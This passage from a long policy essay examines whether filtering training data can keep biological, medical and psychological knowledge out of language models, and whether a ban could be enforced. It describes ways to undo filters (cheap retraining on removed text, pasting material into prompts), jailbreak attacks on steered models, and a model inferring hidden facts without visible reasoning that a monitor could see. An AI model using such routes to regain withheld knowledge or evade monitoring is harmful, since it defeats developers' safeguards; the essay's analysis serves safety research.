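The figures for document filtering differ by a factor of nearly a thousand, and *Deep Ignorance* reports an even higher figure. This is probably partly because the studies defined catching up differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, but the unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, which are written differently. A filtered model could therefore catch up quickly by learning how such papers are written, without learning much medicine. Shilov and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of text, Wikipedia articles, so learning the style would have helped much less. *Deep Ignorance* used factual questions,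 where style hardly helps. If this is right, the low figures make useful knowledge look easier to restore than it is. But nobody has run all three measures on the same model, and the studies also differ in subject, model size and training methods.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn to predict the missing parts of protein sequences as chatbots learn to predict words. Biologists use these models to design and study proteins, and developers usually release the weights. Protein sequences aren't human-generated text, but they raise the same question about filtering. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions of other proteins. The effect was larger in larger models. Further training on the removed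 sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance, and for the largest model it cost $47 to $79 in computing time. The further training also made that model slightly worse at predicting other proteins, but this probably wouldn't deter someone interested only in viruses.

This is strong evidence against the fourth premise when the missing data are easy to get, as they were for Maiwald and colleagues. The cost rose with model size, but it started so low that it would have to rise enormously to stop a determined group.

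### Models that can search or reason

The third premise is well supported for precise facts found in a small share of documents, at least in models with up to about 7 billion parameters. A model that never trains on those documents mostly doesn't know the facts. Support for the fourth premise is much weaker. The effect of filtering survives retraining that isn't meant to restore the knowledge, and it probably stops a casual user, but it doesn't stop someone who has the missing text, some technical skill and about $100. If a company keeps the weights private, the main ways to get around a filter are putting the missing text in the prompt and letting the model search the web.

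The effect of filtering on the most capable models is much harder to predict. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 Astra trained on at least 18 times as much text as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering has a larger effect in larger models, but they measured this by comparing each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. Roland and colleagues caution that in absolute terms their larger models were still better at the forgotten subjects than their smaller ones. A model's usefulness to someone who wants help with a weapon depends on this absolute ability, however much better an unfiltered version would have done.

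The trend might also reverse. Rathi and Radford suggest that a capable enough model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a handful the model finds through a search tool. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

A capable model might also infer the missing knowledge from what it does know. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, raises this possibility, which none of these experiments tests. A model that knows chemistry may be able to infer why a reaction fails, but it can't infer the result of an experiment when what it knows is consistent with more than one outcome. Filtering therefore probably works better for findings that someone had to discover in a laboratory than for principles that follow from others.

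Rathi and Radford see an advantage even then, because a model that has to reason its way to an answer usually writes out many intermediate steps, which give a monitoring system more chances to notice what the user wants. This helps only if a company runs the model and watches its output.

In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien is more pessimistic about open-weight models than the title of his own study might suggest. He worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models improve. He thinks the real solution is a model that can neither learn dangerous material nor reason about it when it appears in the prompt. He says that nobody yet knows how to build one, and that scaling up existing methods won't be enough because the necessary science is missing.

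## Whether knowledge of human psychology could be filtered out, and at what cost

The filters in biology and medicine targeted subjects that models can learn only from text that states the facts precisely. Much of what models know about people instead comes from writers who weren't trying to teach psychology. Models also pick up toxic language this way, so experiments on filtering toxic text are a useful second guide to what a psychology filter would do.

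### Precise facts and scattered knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter worked well, but two other teams that removed harmful text from training data found that the resulting chatbots were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the results differed because knowledge is different from propensity. A scientific fact is precise, and a model learns it from a small share of the documents, so removing those documents prevents the model from learning it. Rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime doesn't depend on precise facts, so it can't be traced to a small set of documents.

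They present this as speculation. As a partial check, they attacked models that one of the other teams had released. The filtered versions didn't consistently resist harmful retraining better than the unfiltered ones, and they were vulnerable to prompts containing examples of bad behaviour.

Knowledge of human psychology doesn't fit neatly on either side. Knowing what frightens a grandmother counts as knowledge because a fraudster can use it, but it isn't precise and doesn't come from a few documents. The table applies the hypothesis to several things a model might know or do. The last column is a prediction, since the tests of the biology and toxicity filters didn't cover it.

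| What the model knows or does | Where it appears in text | Would a filter remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The result of one experiment on choices | A few papers and news reports | Probably |
| A named effect, such as anchoring | Textbooks, business books, passing mentions | The name and definition, mostly |
| A sense of what frightens or flatters someone | Novels, letters, forums, news | Probably not |
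| An inclination to flatter | Throughout ordinary text, and in users' ratings | Probably not |

A filter could probably catch explicit discussion of anchoring, because the effect has a name and a definition. Keywords alone would struggle, since "anchor" can also mean a ship's anchor or a news presenter, and "framing" can refer to carpentry, but a classifier that reads the context could distinguish most of these uses. However, sellers opened with a high price long before psychologists studied the effect, and a model can learn to do the same from any account of buying a used car. The filtered model might be unable to define anchoring or estimate its strength, but a fraudster only needs it to suggest a high opening price.

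### What happened when researchers filtered toxic text

Toxic language is common enough that a model's training data will almost certainly include it. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) cites an estimate that an automatic rating tool would class 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents as toxic.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text after removing documents above various toxicity scores. The filtered models wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising it. Removing only the least toxic documents instead produced the models that recognised toxicity best.

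Filtering for toxicity also reduced scores on most question-answering tests, even though these had nothing to do with toxicity. Removing 24% of the text lowered the average by 2.0%, and removing 39% lowered it by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues note that the scores may have fallen simply because the models were trained on less text. That seems unlikely to be the whole reason, because a filter for writing quality removed more than half of the text and the average still rose slightly, although that filter had the advantage of removing bad writing. Books may be part of the explanation. They were the most toxic kind of source in the study and also among the best written, so a toxicity filter removes a lot of good prose.

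*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering makes a chatbot's refusals more durable. The researchers rated web documents for harmfulness, with 0 as the safest score, and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections. They then trained each model to refuse harmful requests. Finally, they trained it a little further on mathematics problems and counted how often harmful requests succeeded, because even harmless training of this kind tends to weaken refusals.

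| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the raw text | 38.8% |
| Only documents rated 0 | 43.8% |
| With documents rated 1–3 rewritten to explain their risks | 33.6% |
| With examples of refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% only weakly supports this, because it is small and the model trained only on safe documents also saw a narrower range of text. Before the mathematics training, their models refused nearly all harmful requests, with or without the changes to pretraining. They have stronger evidence that adding carefully written text about harm helped more than removing harmful text.

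### Why some toxic text can make a model easier to control

The clearest experiment is by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, varying their share of the training data from 0% to 25%. This design avoids the main weakness of ordinary filtering studies because every model gets the same amount of clean text.

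Their explanation concerns how a model stores ideas. A model represents an idea as a direction in its internal activity, and it has more ideas than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for idea i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other ideas j

where each v is a direction of length one. If E is 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from the first idea also moves it 0.8 units along some other idea. In a toy model with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn, a pattern that was rare in the training data overlapped more with the others, and the overlap fell as the researchers added examples of it. A model that has seen little toxic text may therefore store toxicity close to something harmless, so that suppressing one damages the other.

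They tested this on the larger models with several safeguards. The table shows how toxic the models' output was on one of two tests, scored from 0 to 100. "Steering" means pushing the model's activity away from the toxic direction while it writes.

| Safeguard | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
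| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Further training on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Further training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without safeguards, the model trained partly on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, which was trained without it. With any of the safeguards it was less toxic, though only slightly after training on good examples. Strong steering damaged its ability to predict text more than it damaged the clean model's, but weak steering was enough to make it less toxic than the strongly steered clean model, with less damage to text prediction. Once 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, adding more made the steered models more toxic again, though still less toxic than the clean one.

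Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. With strong steering, 46% of attacks succeeded on the clean model and 38.5% on the mixed one. They used only 200 prompts, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

These results support keeping harmful text in training data only when the developer controls the safeguards. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can turn off steering, leaving them with the more toxic of the two models. This matters a great deal for fraud, because criminals have good reason to remove the safeguards.

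Li and colleagues' measurements also suggest that a filter may not be able to remove knowledge scattered through the training data. They trained simple classifiers to tell, from the activity in each part of a model, whether a sentence was toxic. In the model trained with the most 4chan data, these classifiers were on average only about one percentage point more accurate than in the model trained on clean text. The average understates the difference, because the 4chan model had more parts whose classifiers were especially accurate. Still, a model can apparently learn much of what makes a sentence hateful without training on 4chan. The same probably applies to manipulation, and nobody has a comparable source of manipulative text to leave out.

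### Why medicine gave the opposite result

Removing medical words from pretraining made refusals easier to teach, because the model only had to detect unfamiliar words. Rathi and Radford argue that this doesn't contradict the toxicity studies, because clean training text still contains nearly all the words used in insults. A model trained on it would have to detect familiar words being used in an unfamiliar way, which is much harder.

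Manipulation, like toxicity, can be expressed in common words. "Don't tell your mother, she'd only worry" might come from a loving son or from a fraudster who wants to keep the family from getting involved. A model filtered for manipulation would still treat the sentence as ordinary. It might learn to refuse questions that mention loss aversion or the endowment effect, but most people who use those terms are probably students.

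The medical filter's main drawback for refusals was that the model couldn't easily tell one part of the missing subject from another. Filtering out knowledge of influence would probably have the same drawback. The model might be unable to both explain a scam to its target and refuse to write one.

### Learning what no document states

A filter can fail because it misses some documents, or because the model works out the missing knowledge from documents that don't contain it.

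GPT-2 learned some French even though its developers tried to keep its training collection of about eight million web pages in English. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, lists some of the French that got through, such as a politician's remark quoted in the original and then translated. A reader's published notes on the paper put the total amount of French at about 10 megabytes, or about one part in 4,000 of the 40-gigabyte collection. Knowledge of psychology would get through in the same way, for instance in an article about buying a house that spends two sentences on why the asking price matters.

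Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could infer a fact that its training data never stated. They gave GPT-3.5 further training on thousands of statements about the distances between known cities and a place identified only as "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away from it, and the researchers added errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to memorised figures. Afterwards the model could often answer that City 50337 was Paris, that it was in France, and what people eat there. It did this without writing out any reasoning, so nobody reading its output could have seen it work out the city's identity.

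In another test, closer to psychology, they trained models on the results of individual coin flips, and the models could then classify a coin as fair or biased. One flip reveals almost nothing about bias. In 100 flips, a fair coin gives 50 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. Getting 70 heads is therefore four standard deviations above the average, which is very hard to explain by luck. Regularities in human behaviour show up in text similarly. A thousand stories about people who won't sell their falling shares contain evidence of loss aversion that a single story would not, even if none of the writers had heard of the concept.

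Treutlein and colleagues caution that the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models, and that GPT-3.5 failed completely on some mathematical functions. GPT-4 did better, so newer models may well be better still. The researchers also made the task easier than it would be in pretraining by giving the model little besides the clues, whereas real clues are scattered among billions of unrelated sentences. And the model only had to connect a new label to Paris, which it had already learned about.

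The first of these limits matters less for psychology than for a laboratory secret. Clues about human psychology appear throughout human writing, and pretraining directly rewards a model for using them. Pretraining would reward a model much less for inferring a particular step in growing a virus, and the training data might contain no text from which to infer it.

### A worked example of a filter

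Some invented numbers show what a filter for techniques of influence would face. Suppose a collection has a billion documents, of which one million concern such techniques. A filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. Then

missed = 1,000,000 × 0.05 = 50,000

wrongly discarded = 999,000,000 × 0.02 ≈ 20 million

The filter discards about 21 harmless documents for every one it was meant to catch, because the subject is rare and even a small error rate across a huge number of other documents produces many mistakes. If the documents it fails to catch average 800 words, they total 40 million words. That is many times the amount of French text in GPT-2's training data, though in a far larger collection.

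Adjusting the filter reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A filter that flags documents more cautiously might wrongly remove only 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about a million. But if it caught just 70% of the relevant documents, 300,000 would remain.

Losing 20 million documents out of a billion would hardly affect a model's general ability. O'Brien and colleagues removed more than 8% of their documents without an overall decline. But a filter for influence would most often wrongly remove documents that resemble its target, such as advice on calming an anxious child or a bank's warning about fake calls. Suppose the collection has 40 million documents of this kind, and they make up half of the 20 million removed by mistake. The model would then lose a quarter of the documents on the subjects where understanding others is most useful.

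The figure of one million also depends on people agreeing about what counts. Experts mostly agree on whether a paper explains how to modify a virus, but they would disagree about whether to count a novel in which a son talks his mother out of her savings. If novels like that count, the filter has to remove a large part of literature.

Longpre and colleagues measured the general cost of leaving out whole kinds of source, using a mixed collection called the Pile:

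| Source removed | Share of the text | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 13% | +0.2% |
| Biomedical papers (PubMed) | 15% | −1.2% |
| Books | 7% | −2.7% |
| General web pages (Common Crawl) | 27% | −4.8% |

These tests didn't measure knowledge of people, but they suggest how a model's general ability would decline as a ban on training data widened. Banning academic psychology would probably reduce that ability only slightly, which is a point in Skladany's favour. If that ban failed because models could learn the same things from novels and web pages, extending it to them would reduce general ability much more.

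### What people would lose

General benchmark scores don't measure whether a filtered model can still recognise when someone is in trouble. The closest evidence is the toxicity result, where filtering made models worse at recognising what it removed. Filtering might also make them worse at recognising scams. To help a woman who pastes in a message from "the tax office" that demands payment today and asks her to tell no one, a model has to recognise urgency and secrecy as manipulation tactics, which are the same tactics a fraudster would want help with.

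People often express distress indirectly. A man who mentions that he has paid off his debts and found a new home for his dog may be moving abroad, or he may be planning to kill himself. A model trained on little text about how people behave in despair is more likely to miss the risk of suicide and congratulate him on being organised.

A psychology filter would probably weaken chatbots that offer therapy more than those that try to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Therapy for anxiety deals with how people misjudge danger, which overlaps with the research Skladany would exclude. Arguing with a conspiracy theorist probably relies more on facts about the moon landing or a vaccine trial, which the filter would leave in place. Tact would still matter, because someone who feels mocked is likely to stop reading, but a model could learn a good deal of it from ordinary conversation.

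Skladany also suggests that a later ban might cover research on how children develop, to stop companies from using it to manipulate children, and expects this to be relatively uncontroversial. But without this research, a chatbot would give worse answers to a mother asking whether it is normal for a two-year-old to bite, or to a teacher asking about a pupil who has stopped speaking.

*Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of research on training data, cites two studies that found that removing toxic text also removed minority dialects and mentions of minority groups. One of them, by Welbl and colleagues, tested filters that removed any document the rating tool gave more than a 20%, 10% or 5% chance of being toxic. Settings this strict remove a lot of text that is merely unusual by the tool's standards. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues,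 2024) points out that filters also commonly discard discussions of a slur because the slur appears in them.

A filter for manipulation would probably make similar errors. People who have left a controlling partner often describe in detail how the partner cut them off from their friends, and a classifier could easily misclassify these accounts as instructions. It might also flag sermons from churches with an emotional style of preaching but not from quieter ones. A model trained on the filtered data would have less information about these people, and might be worse at detecting when someone is exploiting them.

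### Exceptions, specialist models and rewriting

Supporters of restriction can reply that it wouldn't have to eliminate all of these benefits. Skladany's proposed exceptions for health and education would keep some of them. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a complete one. The company could make the complete model by training the filtered one further on the missing text, rather than starting from scratch. Rathi and Radford expect this to be reasonably efficient for a developer but still quite expensive for an attacker.

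This would work well for institutions. A bank could run a complete model to screen payments, and a clinic could use one under a therapist's supervision, without giving the public access. A platform could also use one to moderate messages, which would address much of the concern about recognising scams.

A specialist tool works less well for the woman with the message from the tax office, because she doesn't know she needs one. If she did, she would already suspect the message. People reveal that they are in trouble while asking a general chatbot about something else. A filtered chatbot could pass such conversations to a specialist model, but it would first have to recognise them, which takes some of the knowledge the filter removed.

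Vetting would also be harder than in virology. A company can ask for proof that someone works in a laboratory, and relatively few people do. Teachers, managers, nurses, charities and salespeople all have legitimate reasons to want a model that understands people. So do advertisers, although Skladany lists ad agencies among the businesses that have long exploited human psychology. If all of them qualified, the restriction would exclude very few people.

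Developers could also rewrite documents instead of deleting them. Maini and colleagues used a language model to turn harmful web pages into safer forms, such as classroom lectures and conversations between a parent and a child. A guide to high-pressure selling could likewise become advice on how to resist it. This should preserve the model's ability to warn people, and Maini and colleagues' results suggest it could also make refusals more durable. The model would still contain the knowledge, however, and a fraudster who got past the refusals could use the advice to pressure people. Rewriting changes what a model is inclined to do, not what it is able to do, so it suits a company that controls access to its model better than one that releases the weights.

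### The experiment that would decide it

To find out whether a psychology filter works, researchers would have to train models that differ only in their training text. Five would be enough for a first attempt:

- a model trained on everything
- a model without behavioural science and neuroscience, as Skladany proposes
- a control without the same amount of randomly chosen text
- a model without any passage, from any source, that a classifier judges to show one person working on another's feelings or biases
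- a second random control to match that larger loss

The same filters would have to apply to later stages of training, including any text written by other models, or the knowledge could return that way. The models should have no web access during the main tests.

Computing costs needn't be an obstacle. Each of Li and colleagues' models took less than 12 hours to train on 16 processors. Models that small probably couldn't hold a persuasive conversation, but Llama 3.1 8B did in the political experiments. A model with roughly 8 billion parameters, like those in the biology experiment, should therefore be large enough if it trains on enough text.

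The researchers would first ask each model about named psychological effects, to confirm that the filter had removed what it was supposed to. They would then ask each model to predict the results of new experiments and the choices of individual people. Each model would also try to persuade volunteers to change an opinion and to do something, such as installing a harmless app. Another test would measure how well the models spot scams and signs of distress in realistic messages. Finally, the researchers would give the filtered models a chapter on persuasion in the prompt, and separately retrain them on the missing text, to see how quickly they caught up.

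The persuasion test needs the most people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two models, each must talk to about

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of people's final ratings after allowing for their initial ones. If σ were 20 points, detecting a difference of 2 points would take 1,600 people per model, or 8,000 for all five. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take 32,000. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited nearly 77,000 for the *Levers* experiments, so even the larger number is feasible.

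Combining the tests would show which premise fails. If the model trained without behavioural science can't define anchoring but predicts people as well as its control does, other text must have taught it the same patterns, and the third premise fails for Skladany's ban. If it predicts people badly but persuades them just as well, the filter removed knowledge that wasn't contributing much to persuasion, which counts against the second premise. On present evidence, the filtered model would most likely be somewhat worse than its control at estimating the size of effects and about as good at persuading.

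The effect of the broader filter is harder to predict. A model trained with it might well persuade fewer people, which would be the best evidence so far that restricting data can reduce manipulation, but it might also miss more of the scams. If it did both, the decision to use the filter would depend on how much each ability had declined. It would also depend on whether fraudsters could restore the model's ability to persuade by pasting in a psychology chapter, while their targets were left with a model that was worse at spotting scams.

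## Who restricts training data now, and whether a ban could be enforced

Some developers filter their training text, but no leading company is known to filter out psychology, and no law requires it. Most rules on AI concern what systems do, and the few that cover training data mainly protect copyright and privacy or target unlawful material.

### What developers disclose about their filters

The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, which mentions a "data processing pipeline" that, among other things, reduces personal information. OpenAI's public summary of training content adds that the company filtered text "for quality and safety" and may use keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching (comparing files with known illegal ones) to remove illegal material. The summary doesn't explain what counts as unsafe, how much text the filters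 removed, or whether the model knows less as a result. In the system card, OpenAI credits part of Astra's improved behaviour to the composition of its pretraining data, so it evidently treats the choice of data as a safety tool.

Anthropic describes its filtering just as briefly. Its *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for two versions of the same 2026 model, lists "deduplication and classification" among its filtering methods but doesn't specify there what the classifiers detect. Anthropic's training summary for Claude Opus 5 describes the company's measures against illegal content as "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Anthropic has published an experiment on filtering out knowledge of weapons, but it doesn't say in these statements whether it uses such a filter for Claude.

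OpenAI released an open-weight model in 2025 and reported in its model card that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, told Fortune that the big companies could afford thorough filtering but are "incredibly secretive" about their data. She attributed the secrecy to competition and fear of copyright claims.

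### Rules on conduct and rules on data

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation applies to conduct, so a developer may train on any psychology book it has lawful access to, as long as the resulting system doesn't use manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. Skladany objects that this threshold is too high. He reads Recital 29, an explanatory note at the start of the Act, as permitting the reward loops that keep people playing video games unless the harm is significant.

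The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, lists harmful manipulation as a risk to assess and data filtering as a possible safety measure. But the code doesn't name any subject that developers should remove from training data. It is voluntary, though the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes it as an adequate way for companies to show that they comply with the law.

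The duty to publish a summary of training content requires disclosure but doesn't forbid developers from using any data. On the official form, developers must explain how they respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content, but they don't have to list the lawful subjects they leave out. A developer that removed every paper on loss aversion could submit the same form as one that removed none. Developers can add other information about data processing in an optional box, but OpenAI and Anthropic both marked it as not applicable.

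Even this modest duty has been hard to enforce. It took effect in August 2025, but *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published nothing as of March 2026. Small open-source teams had complied, and one received top marks. By the autumn the large companies had started to do so too. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that seem to need one but don't have it. One of the 46 is the open-weight model whose biology filter OpenAI described. The lab grades GPT-6 Astra's summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's C and D+.

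The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, on August 29 its AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries, and separate requests about safety to some developers of the most advanced models. (Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives the figure of more than 30 for both kinds of request together.)

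China's rules on generative AI go further by requiring developers to keep unlawful content out of their training data. That includes a good deal of political speech, but an ordinary psychology textbook would normally be lawful. Other Chinese rules cover output. *The other side of AI safety* (2026), LMU Munich's account of work by its researchers Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann, reports that China's internet regulator requires models to give answers the regulator deems safe and to refuse certain requests.

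Some US state privacy laws cover neural data, meaning information recorded from a person's brain or nerves. Skladany cites an amendment to Colorado's privacy law that requires explicit consent to use such data. The amendment protects the person who wears a brain-reading headset, but a developer can still train on a published study of how brains respond to rewards. Skladany finds almost no federal law on AI. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, argues in a paper on public web data that lawmakers should focus on harmful outputs rather than training inputs.

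### Controlling biological data at the source

Biologists have proposed something closer to what Skladany wants. At a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the risks of genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data that could help AI systems design biological weapons. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a plan that sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what a model could learn from the data.

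| Level | What a model could learn | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | How certain viruses spread among animals or cross between species | Verified identity |
| 3 | What makes viruses dangerous to people | Approval of each use |
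| 4 | What makes some variants more dangerous than natural ones | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that keeps the data inside. They would run their programs there and take away only results that someone had checked. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write rules for all scientists, including those at private companies. Researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* reports an estimate that the controls would affect about 1% of biological data.

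*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the worry that this plan could slow the response to an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues partly address this by proposing to lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a major outbreak. But officials would have to lift them within days, because scientists need the data most at the start of an outbreak, when its size is still unclear.

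The developers of ESM3, a protein model, and Evo 2, a genome model, have already voluntarily excluded data on certain viruses from training, and both models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that these developers had to guess what to exclude because there is no expert guidance on which data are risky.

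Excluding data from training has not worked well when people could retrain the model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that brief further training on related data let Evo 2 predict a held-out virus about as well as it predicts familiar material. That result, like the cheap retraining of protein models by Maiwald and colleagues, supports the plan's central idea of controlling the data themselves, since excluding them from one model achieves little while anyone can download them and retrain it. Bloomfield and colleagues add that if the data needed for retraining were secure, developers could release models openly with less concern.

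Data linking a virus's genes to its effects are expensive to produce and come from a limited number of laboratories. Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict only new data, before they spread. These conditions make the plan plausible, but psychology doesn't meet them. The main findings on framing and loss aversion have been in print for more than forty years, and bookshops sell popular accounts of them. Restricting new psychology data would leave these findings available, and it is decades too late to control who has copies of the old data.

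The plan also assumes that a model needs a certain kind of data to gain the matching ability. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that they would have to revise it if models could generalise well enough from less sensitive data. This is probably already how models normally gain knowledge of people. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) offers a complementary approach that controls who may use a finished tool. Applying this approach to a chatbot that understands people would raise the same problems with vetting users as applying it to a specialist model.

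### Checking what went into a model

Skladany would make developers verify that they left out the banned research and document how they did it. Documents could expose a company that had no filter, or one that filtered its pretraining data but forgot to filter its midtraining data, though not a company that lied well. Still, lying to a regulator is risky when dozens of employees know the truth. The EU's requests already work this way. According to Mondaq, a company can face a fine for an incorrect or misleading answer, and the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers aren't good enough.

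He also wants developers to open a random sample of their training data to inspection. If a fraction f of the documents are on the banned subject, the chance that a sample of n documents contains at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that one document in 10,000 in an unfiltered collection reports banned research. A sample of 30,000 documents would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the developer had used a filter that removed 95% of such documents, the chance would fall to 14%. A sample of manageable size could therefore usually show whether a company had filtered its data. It couldn't easily show whether the filter was good or excellent, because a 95% chance of finding a document the filter missed would require a sample of about 600,000.

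This is the strongest of Skladany's measures because it tests compliance with the ban directly. It works only if the inspectors, rather than the company, choose the documents and can confirm that the model was trained on that collection and nothing else. Companies would also object to showing their data to outsiders, but inspectors could work inside the company's systems and take away only their findings, much as scientists do in a trusted research environment.

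The inspectors would also need to agree on whether the ban covers only research or any text from which a model could learn the same findings. They would recognise a journal article on the endowment effect, but a sales blog can describe the same effect without naming it. Checking a sample of the training data could only show whether a company had followed the narrower ban on research.

### Checking what a finished model knows

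Skladany suggests testing the model itself by having government staff try to get it to reveal banned knowledge and by offering hackers bounties for doing the same. Such tests would be good at finding knowledge that a developer had merely trained the model not to reveal, but the results would be poor evidence of a violation, because a model can describe an effect without having been trained on the research.

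Suppose that 99 out of 100 models trained on behavioural economics papers can explain anchoring, and that 95 out of 100 trained without them can too, because newspapers and business websites also explain it. A correct explanation would then raise the odds that a model's developer broke the ban by a factor of only 1.04 (99/95). A hacker who used such an explanation as evidence could therefore collect a bounty from a developer that had obeyed the law.

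Similar problems already arise in computer security. In a 2026 system card, Anthropic writes that any skill Claude Sonnet 5 shows in cyberattack tasks probably comes from its general abilities rather than targeted training. A regulator who found that skill could not conclude that Anthropic had trained the model on a manual for attackers.

A better test would be to ask the model for something it could hardly have worked out or picked up elsewhere, such as the exact wording of an obscure paper. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) tests Evo 2 in a similar way, by giving it the short opening of a genetic sequence and checking whether it continues with a sequence from its training data. An inspector could do the same with the first lines of psychology articles. If the model continued several of them word for word, it would be good evidence that the model was trained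 on those articles or on copies of them. Failure to do so would be little evidence that it wasn't, because models don't memorise most of their training data.

Publishers could make the test more sensitive. Bloomfield and colleagues propose putting hidden markers and decoy entries in restricted datasets to trace leaks and catch intruders. A journal could also add a unique, meaningless string of characters to each new article. A model that completed the string would probably have trained on the article. This wouldn't help with articles already in circulation, and a developer could avoid detection by having another model paraphrase the text before training.

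All of these tests have to run without web access, or the model may simply look the answer up.

### Market access and treaties

Skladany expects that foreign companies would obey an American ban to keep their American customers. The EU's experience gives him some support. Companies from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before offering a general-purpose model, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a report on the Act's enforcement, notes that the August requests also went to Chinese companies. The AI Accountability Lab has graded training summaries from Chinese developers including DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent.

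But filling in a form takes little effort, and DeepSeek's form received a D+ on both measures. Removing a subject from the training data means training a new model, which Skladany admits takes a lot of resources. A foreign company might do this for a market as large as the United States, or it might offer a filtered model there and an unfiltered one everywhere else. The threat of exclusion also gives companies a reason to comply only if they expect inspections to catch them.

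A treaty would depend on the same inspections. Skladany argues that international limits on nuclear weapons and gene editing have largely held, so limits on training data could too. But nuclear inspectors look for large plants and rare materials, whereas a complete library of behavioural economics fits on a memory stick. Bloomfield and colleagues also think their plan can't work in the long run unless every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules, though it can at least begin with data that don't exist yet.

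### Models that a ban can't reach

A criminal who wants a model with the banned knowledge can use an open-weight one already in circulation, such as the small Llama model that researchers made more persuasive with a reward model in the political experiments. A ban could cover new open-weight models if the law applied to their developers. The EU already requires training summaries even for models released under an open licence, Arab48 reports. But once a filtered model is public, a user can train it at home on a few psychology textbooks.

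Skladany concedes that a ban would not stop every bad actor but argues that doing something is better than doing nothing. A stronger argument is that many criminals use whatever is most convenient. Gressel and colleagues asked workers from scam compounds about AI, and all of them had used ChatGPT, whose developer could be made to comply with a ban. Old models also fall behind new ones, so a fraudster might prefer a new model trained without text about anchoring to an old one trained with it. But the scam compound workers mostly wanted help with translation and polished writing, which a filtered model would provide just as well.

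### A power to decide what models may know

Skladany cites China's censorship of Tiananmen Square as proof that a ban is feasible. He writes that the system is so successful Pakistan adopted it. He argues that if governments can use censorship to control their citizens, they can also use it to protect them.

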